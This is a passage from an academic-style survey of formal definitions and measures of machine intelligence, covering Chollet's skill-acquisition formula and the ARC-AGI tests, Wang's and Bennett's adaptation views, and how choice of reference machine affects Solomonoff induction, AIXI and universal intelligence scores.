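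Chen also objects that defining intelligence as prediction alone would make weather-forecasting systems intelligent, which most people would deny. Gamez's approach allows a partial answer, since it measures intelligence relative to a set of environments. Gamez already credits machine-learning systems with superhuman intelligence in their own areas and very little elsewhere, and a weather model would likewise be highly intelligent only about the weather. This answer is consistent, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "intelligence".

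A definition that requires both accurate prediction and benefit may still include systems that don't seem intelligent. Suppose somebody connects a weather model to a motor that closes a window whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30%. The system predicts accurately, acts on its predictions and keeps the carpet dry, but few people would think the motor had made it intelligent. This may be because its abilities are too narrow, or because it has no interest of its own in the outcome.

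If the system needs an interest of its own, Chen has to say what counts as a benefit for it. That benefit looks a lot like the reward Chen rejected as a definition of intelligence. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, observes that Legg and Hutter's measure presupposes a reward function specified from outside. Chen's microworlds need one too, because the examiner must give every participant the same target for the comparison to be fair.

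Chen's definition still differs from Legg and Hutter's in how it treats an impossibly large table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter would give the table the same score as a person who earned the same rewards, but Chen could deny that it is intelligent because it earns them without predicting anything. An examiner using Chen's definition therefore has to know how well a system does and something about how it works, or at least how it responds when its information changes.

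In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) raises a more general doubt. He agrees that prediction and reward are extremely useful for achieving goals and closely related to intelligence in humans and animals, but he questions mathematical definitions that extend this relationship far beyond them. The same doubt applies to the three-part rule, which assumes that an intelligent system prefers some outcomes to others.

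### Do AI agents only react?

Chen says that current AI systems are good at reactive prediction but lack spontaneous prediction, and concludes that the AI agents now widely used in business aren't intelligent. Some systems make inferences at regular intervals without outside input, but Chen says they still lack gainability.

This is a fair description of an image classifier, which receives a picture, gives an answer and stops. It fits the AI agents of late 2026 much less well. These agents run a language model in a loop so that it can plan, act, read the result and revise the plan, sometimes on a task that would take a skilled person more than a day. A programming agent may predict that a change will fix a bug, find that a test still fails, and look for another explanation. It has then revised a forecast in response to feedback, as Chen requires of spontaneous prediction. The agent usually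 stores the revision in its notes and leaves the underlying network unchanged, but Chen's definition doesn't specify where the revision must happen.

GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when an adapter preserved its reasoning between requests. An agent that only reacted to each new screen would gain little from its earlier reasoning. The difference also suggests that how far a system can predict spontaneously depends partly on the software around the model.

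After a user's initial request, an agent can compare many possible steps before it receives any new information from outside. Its predictions could still be said to always have an outside trigger, since a user normally has to start it. But the same is true of Chen's example of learning to predict, a student preparing for an exam, because a teacher has to hand the student the exam paper.

Gainability is harder to assess. Current agents can propose several approaches to a problem and check which works best, so they have a form of both abilities Chen lists. It is less clear that their success depends on prediction, although one theorem implies that sufficiently general agents must contain a predictive model of their environment. Chen also connects gainability with a sense that things matter to oneself, which AI systems may well lack. But Chen counts working hard only for one's family as intelligent,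 because people can value something more than themselves. So an agent that works only for its user doesn't fail the test merely because the user benefits. To exclude it, Chen would have to show that the agent doesn't value the result at all, and the definition gives no way to check this.

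## Intelligence as efficient learning and adaptation

Universal intelligence and pragmatic general intelligence both measure an agent by its results. An agent can get the same score whether it learned its skills quickly, needed long practice or had them built in. Goertzel's efficient version divides by computation but doesn't account for knowledge or practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by results, however many tasks they cover, because developers can get them by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice.

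### How to buy a skill

A system can perform a task well because its designer built in the answer. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ question and writes the method as a program, the program will answer such questions perfectly, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

The other way is to supply more data. For example, a table could store past situations with the right action for each and, in a new situation, copy the action from the most similar stored one. The table would barely generalize, but it could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited examples. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of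 OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with other tasks. Chollet argues that we can't draw the same conclusion about a machine that became good at chess in some other way.

Legg and Hutter could reply that a skill built for one game hardly affects their score, which is why Deep Blue does so badly on it. This reply fails if someone builds a machine with skills for thousands of environments, because they would then have to call it intelligent. They would probably accept that, as they do for an impossibly large table of stored answers. Chollet wants to know how the machine will cope with a task that neither it nor its developer foresaw.

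### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The definition separates the learner from what it produces. An *intelligent system* trains on a task and generates a *skill program*, which then faces the evaluation alone. A training algorithm is an intelligent system in this sense, and the finished network that plays one particular game is a skill program. The system's intelligence is

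the average, over tasks in the scope, of *ω* × *θ* × Σ *P*(*C*) × *GD* / (Priors + Experience)

The *scope* is the set of tasks that count, and *ω* is the value of solving each one. Whoever uses the measure has to choose both. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds. *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task. *C* is a *curriculum*, meaning one possible course of training, and *P*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that learns the task half the time gets half the credit it otherwise would.

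The other three terms are amounts of information. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves the task. *K*(*S*) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and *K*(*S* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* given *x* as input.

Priors = (*K*(*S*) − *K*(*S* | initial system)) / *K*(*S*)

A system's priors for a task are the share of the solution that it has before it starts. Only relevant knowledge counts, so an encyclopedia stored inside a chess program would barely change its priors for chess.

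Experience = Σ (*K*(*S* | system) − *K*(*S* | system, new data)) / *K*(*S*), summed over training steps

The experience counted at each step is the amount of information about the solution that the system could have gained from the new data. If the system fails to absorb a fact, the fact counts again the next time it appears. In a course of a hundred steps, a quick learner who gets everything from the first ten has ten steps of experience, even after completing the course, while a slow learner who needs all hundred has a hundred.

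*GD* = *K*(*S* | initial system, simplest training solution) / *K*(*S*)

*GD*, the *generalization difficulty*, is the share of the solution that the initial system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training don't together provide. In Chollet's example, a system has to label points on a line. Its training data are two points, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails in the evaluation, where the point is −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly.

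This term puts Chollet at odds with Solomonoff. Suppose the training data is 01010101 and the source keeps alternating. The simplest program that fits the past also predicts the future, so the generalization difficulty is zero and a perfect forecast earns no credit. Chollet accepts this and says intelligence is not curve-fitting. But finding the simplest rule can be extremely hard. An astronomer who discovered a short law behind a long table of planetary positions would get no credit under the formula if the planets kept following that law, which seems wrong.

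### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and two systems both reach the required skill every time. Each starts with 20 of the 100 bits. The lessons contain another 50, and the remaining 30 are the generalization difficulty. One system absorbs each lesson the first time, while the other needs to hear everything three times. A third system already has 95 of the bits built in. With *ω* and *θ* both set to 1, the scores are:

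| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Built-in expert | 0.95 | 0 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |

All three would score equally on a test of skill. The built-in expert scores lower on learning efficiency because its knowledge both raises the priors and leaves it little to generalize.

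Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, since they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to research rather than as the only correct definition. In practice, he recommends comparing systems with similar priors to see which reaches a fixed level of skill with less experience.

### Adapting with too little

Chollet's formula does not account for computation. It could be extended to cover computing time, energy or risk, but Chollet thinks information is the most useful thing to count for now. Limited resources are central to Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

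Wang means three things by "insufficient". The system has finite processing power and memory, it has to work in real time on tasks that can arrive at any moment, and it must be open to tasks and information that its designer never anticipated. Because such a system can't consider everything, it has to decide what to think about, what to forget and when to stop. Wang regards these decisions as a central part of intelligence.

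AIXI falls outside this definition because, although it lacks knowledge of its environment, it has unlimited computation and never has to choose what to process. The computable version, AIXI*tl*, has finite resources but still doesn't work in real time, since the environment must pause while it finishes an enormous calculation.

Hutter's side can answer that an ideal is useful even if nobody can reach it, because engineers can try to get closer. Wang thinks the best method under tight limits may look nothing like a simplified version of the best method without limits. In Legg and Veness's experiments, MC-AIXI, the agent closest in design to AIXI, came first only when it had plenty of time to learn, which is a little evidence for Wang's view.

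Wang's definition has its own drawbacks. It provides no score, so it can't be used to rank two adaptive systems by intelligence. It also implies that a system stops being intelligent at a task once it has all the knowledge and computing power the task needs. This seems right for a program that has stored every possible game of noughts and crosses, but less natural for a person who has mastered something.

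### An artificial scientist

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also treats intelligence as adaptation. In a short 2025 overview of the field, Bennett describes artificial general intelligence as an *artificial scientist*. Such a system would choose what to investigate, run experiments and learn what causes what. It would also have to balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already has. Solomonoff's predictor wouldn't qualify because it only receives observations and can't run experiments.

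When hypotheses fit the data equally well, Solomonoff gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, while Bennett prefers the one that imposes the *weakest* constraint, meaning the one compatible with the most cases. Suppose a system has seen that 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. It could store these two facts as a list or adopt the general rule for addition. The rule is weaker in Bennett's sense because it covers all sums rather than just these two, but the list may well be shorter in a language without a symbol for addition.

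Bennett argues for weaker hypotheses, those that allow more cases, by counting the tasks each hypothesis fits. The cases seen so far belong to some larger, unknown task. A hypothesis that allows three further cases is correct for any task made up of the known cases and any subset of those three, so it fits 2³ = 8 possible tasks. A hypothesis that allows five further cases fits 32. If all tasks are equally likely, the weaker hypothesis is more likely to generalize, whatever its length. Bennett proved a version of this in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). In the paper's binary arithmetic experiments, the weakest hypotheses generalized at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest ones.

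The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is incompatible with Solomonoff's prior. If processes with short programs are in fact more likely, preferring short descriptions will help on average. Bennett instead explains the success of Occam's razor by arguing that weak constraints often happen to have simple forms, so people who look for simplicity tend to find weakness as well. The arithmetic experiments fit this explanation, but they are too small to show which assumption about the world is true.

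### The ARC tests

Chollet published the definition together with the first version of a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to pick out the shape that appears most often.

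Chollet designed ARC to control the terms in the formula, although it doesn't calculate any of them. The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the ideas that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which keeps experience low. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

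In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that could cope with ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests and an annual competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24% on the private puzzles of a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

Chollet had already listed weaknesses in the first test, including that it marked each puzzle only right or wrong. Chollet suggested that a better test would let the test-taker experiment and measure how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, does something close to this. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of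 actions a player takes in a game it has never seen.

About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline, which is the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. An agent that needs no more actions than the baseline gets full credit for the level. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty beyond the baseline is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

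Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on these games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness* (the software that connects a model to the games). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a run at the model's maximum effort, which scored 98.6% with the harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

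The test's designers had expected even a model that solved a game to need far more exploration than a person. The results were instead closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model had inferred how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do.

Other models soon caught up. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores that Faisal reports for the newer models.

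| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. If it doesn't record something, it may have to take extra actions to find it out again, which lowers its score. Chollet's formula also penalizes relearning. Astra's standard score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, while its score with preserved reasoning never fell below 96.7%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, which also treats all companies' models alike. The harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move.

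Smaller systems can also do well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open-source language model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents tested their ideas about a game's rules by trying a few actions at a time, and they kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, rather like Bennett's artificial scientist. Frieder's team did not train any weights on the test games.

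### Does pretraining count as experience?

Astra had trained on an enormous amount of data before its first move, so its actions in a game are only a small part of its experience. Whether its result shows high intelligence under Chollet's definition depends on how one counts that training.

The same model can get very different scores on the same game, depending on when we start counting its experience. We could start at the first move and treat everything the model already knows as priors. Suppose the shortest solution to the game is again 100 bits long, and pretraining has given the model 60 of them. If the model gets another 10 from playing and the generalization difficulty is 0.3, its score is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, the same as the quick learner's. If we instead start counting before pretraining, and the model had to see the relevant information fifty times before absorbing it, its experience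 is 50 × 0.6 = 30 before the game begins. Since generalization difficulty can't exceed 1, the score is then at most about 0.03.

Chollet's original rule, stricter than either option, was that nobody should use a test like ARC on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A large language model has more than core knowledge, so by that rule these results aren't a fair measure of its intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 does not count pretraining and measures only how efficiently a system learns once it starts playing the game.

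There is a reasonable case for not deducting points for the models' pretraining, since the human players weren't penalized for their decades of experience or their evolved abilities. The games in the semi-private set were also meant to be new to the models, so pretraining shouldn't have supplied their solutions. It could still have supplied general knowledge about games, such as how to search a maze or keep track of a moving guard. One of the public games, for example, is a maze with guards and patrols, a familiar kind of game with new details.

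It is hard to say how much this helped. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues still thought that training data coverage limited the reasoning of leading models. Astra's result makes that view harder to defend, at least in a strong form, but the test can't distinguish a model that learns well from one that has seen many similar things.

Systems without pretraining offer a cleaner comparison. CompressARC learns each puzzle from scratch by looking for a short description of it. ARC Prize reports that it solved roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1, the original test, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network only on the puzzles, in an hour and a half, and considers the test still unsolved as a measure of learning from little data. Leading language models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. If pretraining counts as experience, Vakde's network could be more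 intelligent than they are by Chollet's formula, even though it is far less useful.

The result also looks less efficient if one counts resources, as Wang would. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The organizers had said before the results came in that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was generally intelligent. They maintained this position in September, when The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, so they cover only a small part of that range of skills.

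It is also unclear how well the scores predict performance on other tasks. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had established this for the first test, but guessed that a system with human-level results on it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 have already proved misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol had settled a longstanding open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but its official score was only 7.78%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. A high score is better evidence, because a system probably could not play dozens of unfamiliar games this efficiently without learning quickly, but it is evidence only of learning the rules of a small, closed world. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will include tasks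 that require new ideas.

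## Whether the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of simplicity

Solomonoff, Legg and Hutter, and Chollet all measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. That length depends on the programming language, or reference machine. For example, 01010101 has a shorter program in a language with an instruction for alternating two symbols than in a language without one. Choosing a different language may therefore change an agent's forecasts, choices and intelligence score.

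### The invariance theorem

The usual defence is that the choice matters only up to a constant. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translator, a program that tells it how to run the other machine's programs. If the translator has *c* bits, nothing can need more than *c* extra bits on the new machine. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the result for two machines *U* and *U*′ as

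| *K*_U(*x*) − *K*_U′(*x*) | ≤ *c*, for every object *x*

The constant *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*. A disagreement of 100 bits matters a lot for a 50-bit object but hardly at all for a million-bit object.

This is enough to protect prediction in the long run. Changing the machine raises the limit on wrong guesses by Solomonoff's predictor from *K* to at most *K* + *c*, so the extra errors are finite even though the sequence is infinite. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of *c*, and Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a bad enough machine can make the limit on wrong guesses as large as one likes. Researchers in this field deal with this by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026). That approach works well for prediction but much less well for agents, because hardly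 any interesting theorem about agents holds for every universal machine.

### A bet the agent never takes

In the running example, "alternating" had a weight of 2⁻³ and "fair coin" a weight of 2⁻². After 01010101, the forecast probability of another 0 was 0.996, and the agent paid 0.6 for a bet that would return 1 if a 0 came next.

Suppose another machine needs ten more bits to describe alternation, so its starting weight is 2⁻¹³, while the coin's starting weight stays the same. After eight symbols the coin's weight has fallen to 2⁻¹⁰, which is eight times the weight of "alternating". The forecast for 0 is 1/9 + 8/9 × 1/2 = 5/9, or about 0.556. The bet has an expected value of −0.044, so an agent that looks one step ahead declines it.

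Two more alternating symbols would raise the agent's forecast for the next one enough to make the bet worth taking. Eight would raise it to about 0.985, and ten would restore the original 0.996, one symbol for each extra bit. But suppose the source prints a symbol only when the agent bets, and each new bet is on the symbol that would continue the alternation. The agent declines and sees no new symbol, so its forecast stays the same and it will decline the same offer forever, even if every bet would have won.

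In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) study gaps of this kind, which econometricians call *identification problems*. More data of the same sort doesn't help. A doctor who gives every patient treatment A can collect records for decades without learning how those patients would have done on treatment B.

In this case, looking further ahead solves the agent's problem. If it expects four offers, it can plan to bet until it first loses. This plan would earn 1.6 in total if the outcomes alternate and lose less than 0.2 on average if they come from a coin. Weighted by probability, these give an expected gain of about 0.011, so the agent should start betting. (With three offers, the plan's expected value is still negative.) AIXI looks much further ahead than this, so one might hope that it would always explore enough to overcome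 a bad prior.

### A prior that locks AIXI in

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the ranking depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which determines which environments count as simple. Hutter invented AIXI, so this is not a hostile critique.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as "always press the left button". They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight and shares the rest among all computable environments in the ordinary way. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has some weight. They call it the *dogmatic prior*.

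Suppose the threatening environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary prior, or about 0.91 against 0.09. If total reward can't exceed 1, the agent expects at most 0.09 from departing from the policy, even if doing so would really earn 1. It will therefore keep pressing the left button as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.1. While it obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so experience doesn't change their weights.

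The policy can be very bad. Leike and Hutter give the example of guessing the next bit of a sequence with a policy that is right only a third of the time. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior will stick to this policy, although it could do better by tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about its next reward will not, because it ignores later punishment. Looking ahead, which helped the agent in the betting example, therefore keeps this one following a bad policy.

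The dogmatic machine works well for prediction. In this example it needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, so it raises the limit on wrong guesses by at most four. AIXI with this prior learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, but it never learns about the alternatives to that policy.

Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. Its machine reads *m* random bits at the start of each program to decide which of the agent's actions to reverse. Every pattern of reversals has the same weight, so all actions have the same expected result and every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss because even its shortest program has more than *m* bits.

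### No policy loses everywhere

AIXI can behave foolishly with some priors. Pareto optimality needs no weights, but it cannot rank agents across all computable environments. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

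The proof constructs "buddy environments" for each policy, which show that no other policy can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. For example, if a clever policy beats "do nothing" somewhere, there must be a history at which the two first choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing at that moment and 0 forever to an agent that does anything else. The clever policy does worse in that environment.

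This also removes some common ground between the accounts. Under Goertzel's score, no choice of weights can rank an agent below another if it does at least as well in every environment. But when all computable environments are included, this rule never settles a comparison between agents that differ in performance, so their ranking depends on the weights.

### The ranking reversed

The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of agents A and B. A earns 0.9 in environment X and nothing in environment Y, while B earns 0.5 in X and 1.0 in Y. In the original comparison, X had a complexity of 3 and Y a complexity of 10. Another reference machine could swap these complexities, and therefore the weights of the two environments.

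| Agent | Score if X has complexity 3 and Y has 10 | Score if X has complexity 10 and Y has 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.113 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.063 | 0.125 |

The swap changes each complexity by seven bits, which is within the invariance theorem's bound for any two machines whose translators are at least that long. Real translators are usually much longer. A smaller change can also reverse the ranking, because A leads only while X's program is at least two bits shorter than Y's.

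Leike and Hutter prove the general version: if one machine defines AIXI and another defines the score, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a test that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI forever for its first action and rewards any other. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives a score that is almost the maximum. They conclude that universal intelligence is subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory.

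The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had found a simple way to rig the score some years earlier, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). He builds a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces a chosen environment, such as chess, and all other useful programs must begin with a long string of 0s. Chess then has half of the possible weight, and if the string has eleven 0s, all other environments together have less than 0.001. A chess program that always earned the maximum reward would score about 0.5. An agent that earned nothing at chess would score less than 0.001, however well it did at everything else.

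Nobody would choose one of these contrived machines by accident. Legg and Veness's ranking of six agents didn't change when they varied some details of their programming language, which suggests that sensible choices may often give the same result for easy comparisons. But the theory doesn't define which choices are sensible.

### Objections to simplicity itself

A further objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that an agent's score depends almost entirely on simple environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance in the others almost completely determines the score. Changing the machine can't fix this. Infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, so on any machine a finite number of them will determine all but a tiny fraction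 of the score, as Hibbard notes.

Hibbard adds that Occam's razor may be the wrong principle for an intelligence test. In Solomonoff's theory, programs are possible explanations of the data, so it makes sense to prefer short ones. But a test uses programs as problems for the agent to solve, and longer programs pose harder problems, which arguably should count for more.

The other objection is that nobody has shown that the world is simple. Dominitz and Manski welcome Legg and Hutter's proposal to judge agents across many environments, but reject Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them. They accept that simplicity can be useful for practical reasons, such as saving computation, but know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. People disagree about what "simple" means, and the universe contains both elementary particles and nations.

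Their objection barely affects Solomonoff's bounds, which hold for each computable source whether or not simple sources are common. It is much more serious for universal intelligence, where the weights determine how much each success counts. Rathmanner and Hutter's argument that short programs can be padded in more ways doesn't answer the objection, because they assume that all long programs on some chosen machine are equally likely.

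Hibbard shows that the measure can't distinguish between agents if all environments have the same weight. He considers environments with a limited number of states that never return to the same state, and gives equal weight to all those of the same size. Whenever an agent takes an action in some state, for every environment that gives a reward of 1 there is another that is identical up to that moment but gives a reward of 0. The agent can't have learned which one it is in, because it has never been in that state before. Every agent therefore gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which says that all optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

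The same thing happens with 01010101. Exactly two of the 512 binary strings of nine symbols begin with these eight, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all 512 strings are equally likely, the forecast is 0.5 despite the alternating pattern.

An intelligence test therefore has to favour worlds in which the past is some guide to the future. The no-free-lunch result shows that refusing to choose isn't neutral, though it doesn't show that favouring short programs is the right choice. Dominitz and Manski's own approach needs a choice too. They would list the possible environments, discard any action that another action equals or beats in all of them, and then choose among the rest by some reasonable rule. If the list contains every computable environment, Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that the second step can't discard any policy.

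### Looking for a natural machine

One reply is to look for a reference machine that is natural rather than arbitrary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by considering a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, with a move more likely when the translator between the two machines is shorter. If the moves settled into a stable pattern, the machines visited most often would have a claim to be natural. Leike and Hutter report that no stable pattern exists.

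One could instead allow only machines with short translators to and from some ordinary machine, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine. For the dogmatic machine, the translator in one direction takes only four bits. The translator in the other direction has to contain the policy, so a length limit would exclude complicated dogmas but might well allow a simple one such as "do nothing".

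Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either. Young proves that such an average is another of Solomonoff's priors, so we must still choose the weights given to the machines.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest the more modest approach of arguing that a way of encoding programs is natural, which is easier than arguing that a machine is. Two machines that always produce the same output from the same input give every string the same complexity, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding.

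This seems reasonable for prediction, but it isn't enough for AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, which uses only programs that it can prove don't overestimate the reward they will earn. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic as it runs, and would report an impossibly high reward if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one, so its output always matches the ordinary machine's. But Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore can't verify any program and never acts, although the encoding and all the complexities are unchanged.

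If someone found a natural reference machine, it would settle which of X and Y ranks higher and prevent anyone from rigging the test by choosing a machine. Simple environments would still dominate the score, and Dominitz and Manski could still ask why environments with short programs on that machine should be more likely.

### Making the agent explore

The dogmatic prior works because AIXI explores only when exploring raises its expected reward. Even with an ordinary prior, it may eventually stop exploring because its current strategy seems good enough, and so miss any better option that appears later. One possible remedy is to change the agent instead of the prior.

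*Thompson sampling* does this by picking an environment at random, in proportion to the agent's current probabilities, and acting for a while as if it were the real one. In the betting example, "alternating" has a probability of 1/9, so the agent would pick it about once in nine tries, bet, and begin to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap between this agent and the best policy shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the starting weights. Another agent, BayesExp, adds periods of deliberate exploration and has a similar guarantee.

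Exploring can mean giving up a lot of reward. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent using Thompson sampling tries about fifty buttons on average before it finds the best one, and then needs around 5,000 presses to make up the lost reward, so an impatient agent would do better to keep pressing the 0.99 button.

It can also be dangerous, because BayesExp has to take some actions to which it assigns a high probability of disaster. The guarantee allows this because it compares the agent only with the best that is still achievable from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit is doing as well as any agent could there. The thesis has a stronger result for environments where agents can recover from their mistakes: under certain conditions on how the agent values the future, its average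 loss per step also shrinks to zero.

Exploration is therefore a good remedy for the dogmatic prior wherever mistakes are reversible. But the score still depends on the choice of reference machine, which sets the tester's weights, so changing the machine would still swap the ranks of A and B.

### Fitting the prior to the world

Hibbard's own reply is to make the test resemble the physical world. He would write environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum stops a few trivial environments from determining the score, and the maximum makes the number of environments finite, so the weights needn't shrink as programs get longer. Actions and observations would be numbers rather than arbitrary symbols, so an agent could recognize that a reading of 20.1 is close to 20.0 and expect a similar result, much as people do.

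Young describes a way to use data to choose the machine. The predictor starts with a weight for every universal machine, then multiplies each weight by the probability that machine gave to each sequence in a collection. In the two-hypothesis example, the original machine gives 01010101 a probability of about 0.34, and the machine on which alternation is complicated gives it about 0.0044. One such string therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the original machine by about 76. As the collection grows, the average excess error per sequence falls to zero. Like Solomonoff's method, this one is uncomputable, though Young sees it as an ideal version of training a language model.

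This is the best answer to Dominitz and Manski, since it relies on evidence about which regularities the world contains instead of assuming that simplicity is a good guide. It doesn't free an agent from a dogmatic prior if the agent's only data come from obeying the rule, because those data are fully consistent with the threat of harm for breaking it. Records of other agents that broke the rule without coming to harm would help. Fitting the prior to our world also makes the test less general than originally intended, because it then measures intelligence only for worlds like ours.

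### Letting the environments vote

Alexander compares two agents without giving either a numerical score. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there, regardless of the margin.

With finitely many environments, Arrow's theorem about elections applies. It implies that any voting rule meeting two mild conditions makes one environment a dictator. If X and Y are the only environments, and X prefers A while Y prefers B, the result depends on which of them is the dictator. With infinitely many environments, there are other rules, which use a *free ultrafilter*. This is in effect a complete list of the groups of environments large enough to win. Mathematicians have proved that these lists exist and that nobody can write one down.

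Alexander's method fully answers the complaint about simple environments, since no finite group of environments can win. It arguably goes too far, because the environments anyone will ever encounter form a finite group. An agent could do worse than another in the simplest trillion environments and still rank above it. The method also doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because different lists can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander accepts this and suggests that the lists may measure different kinds of intelligence.

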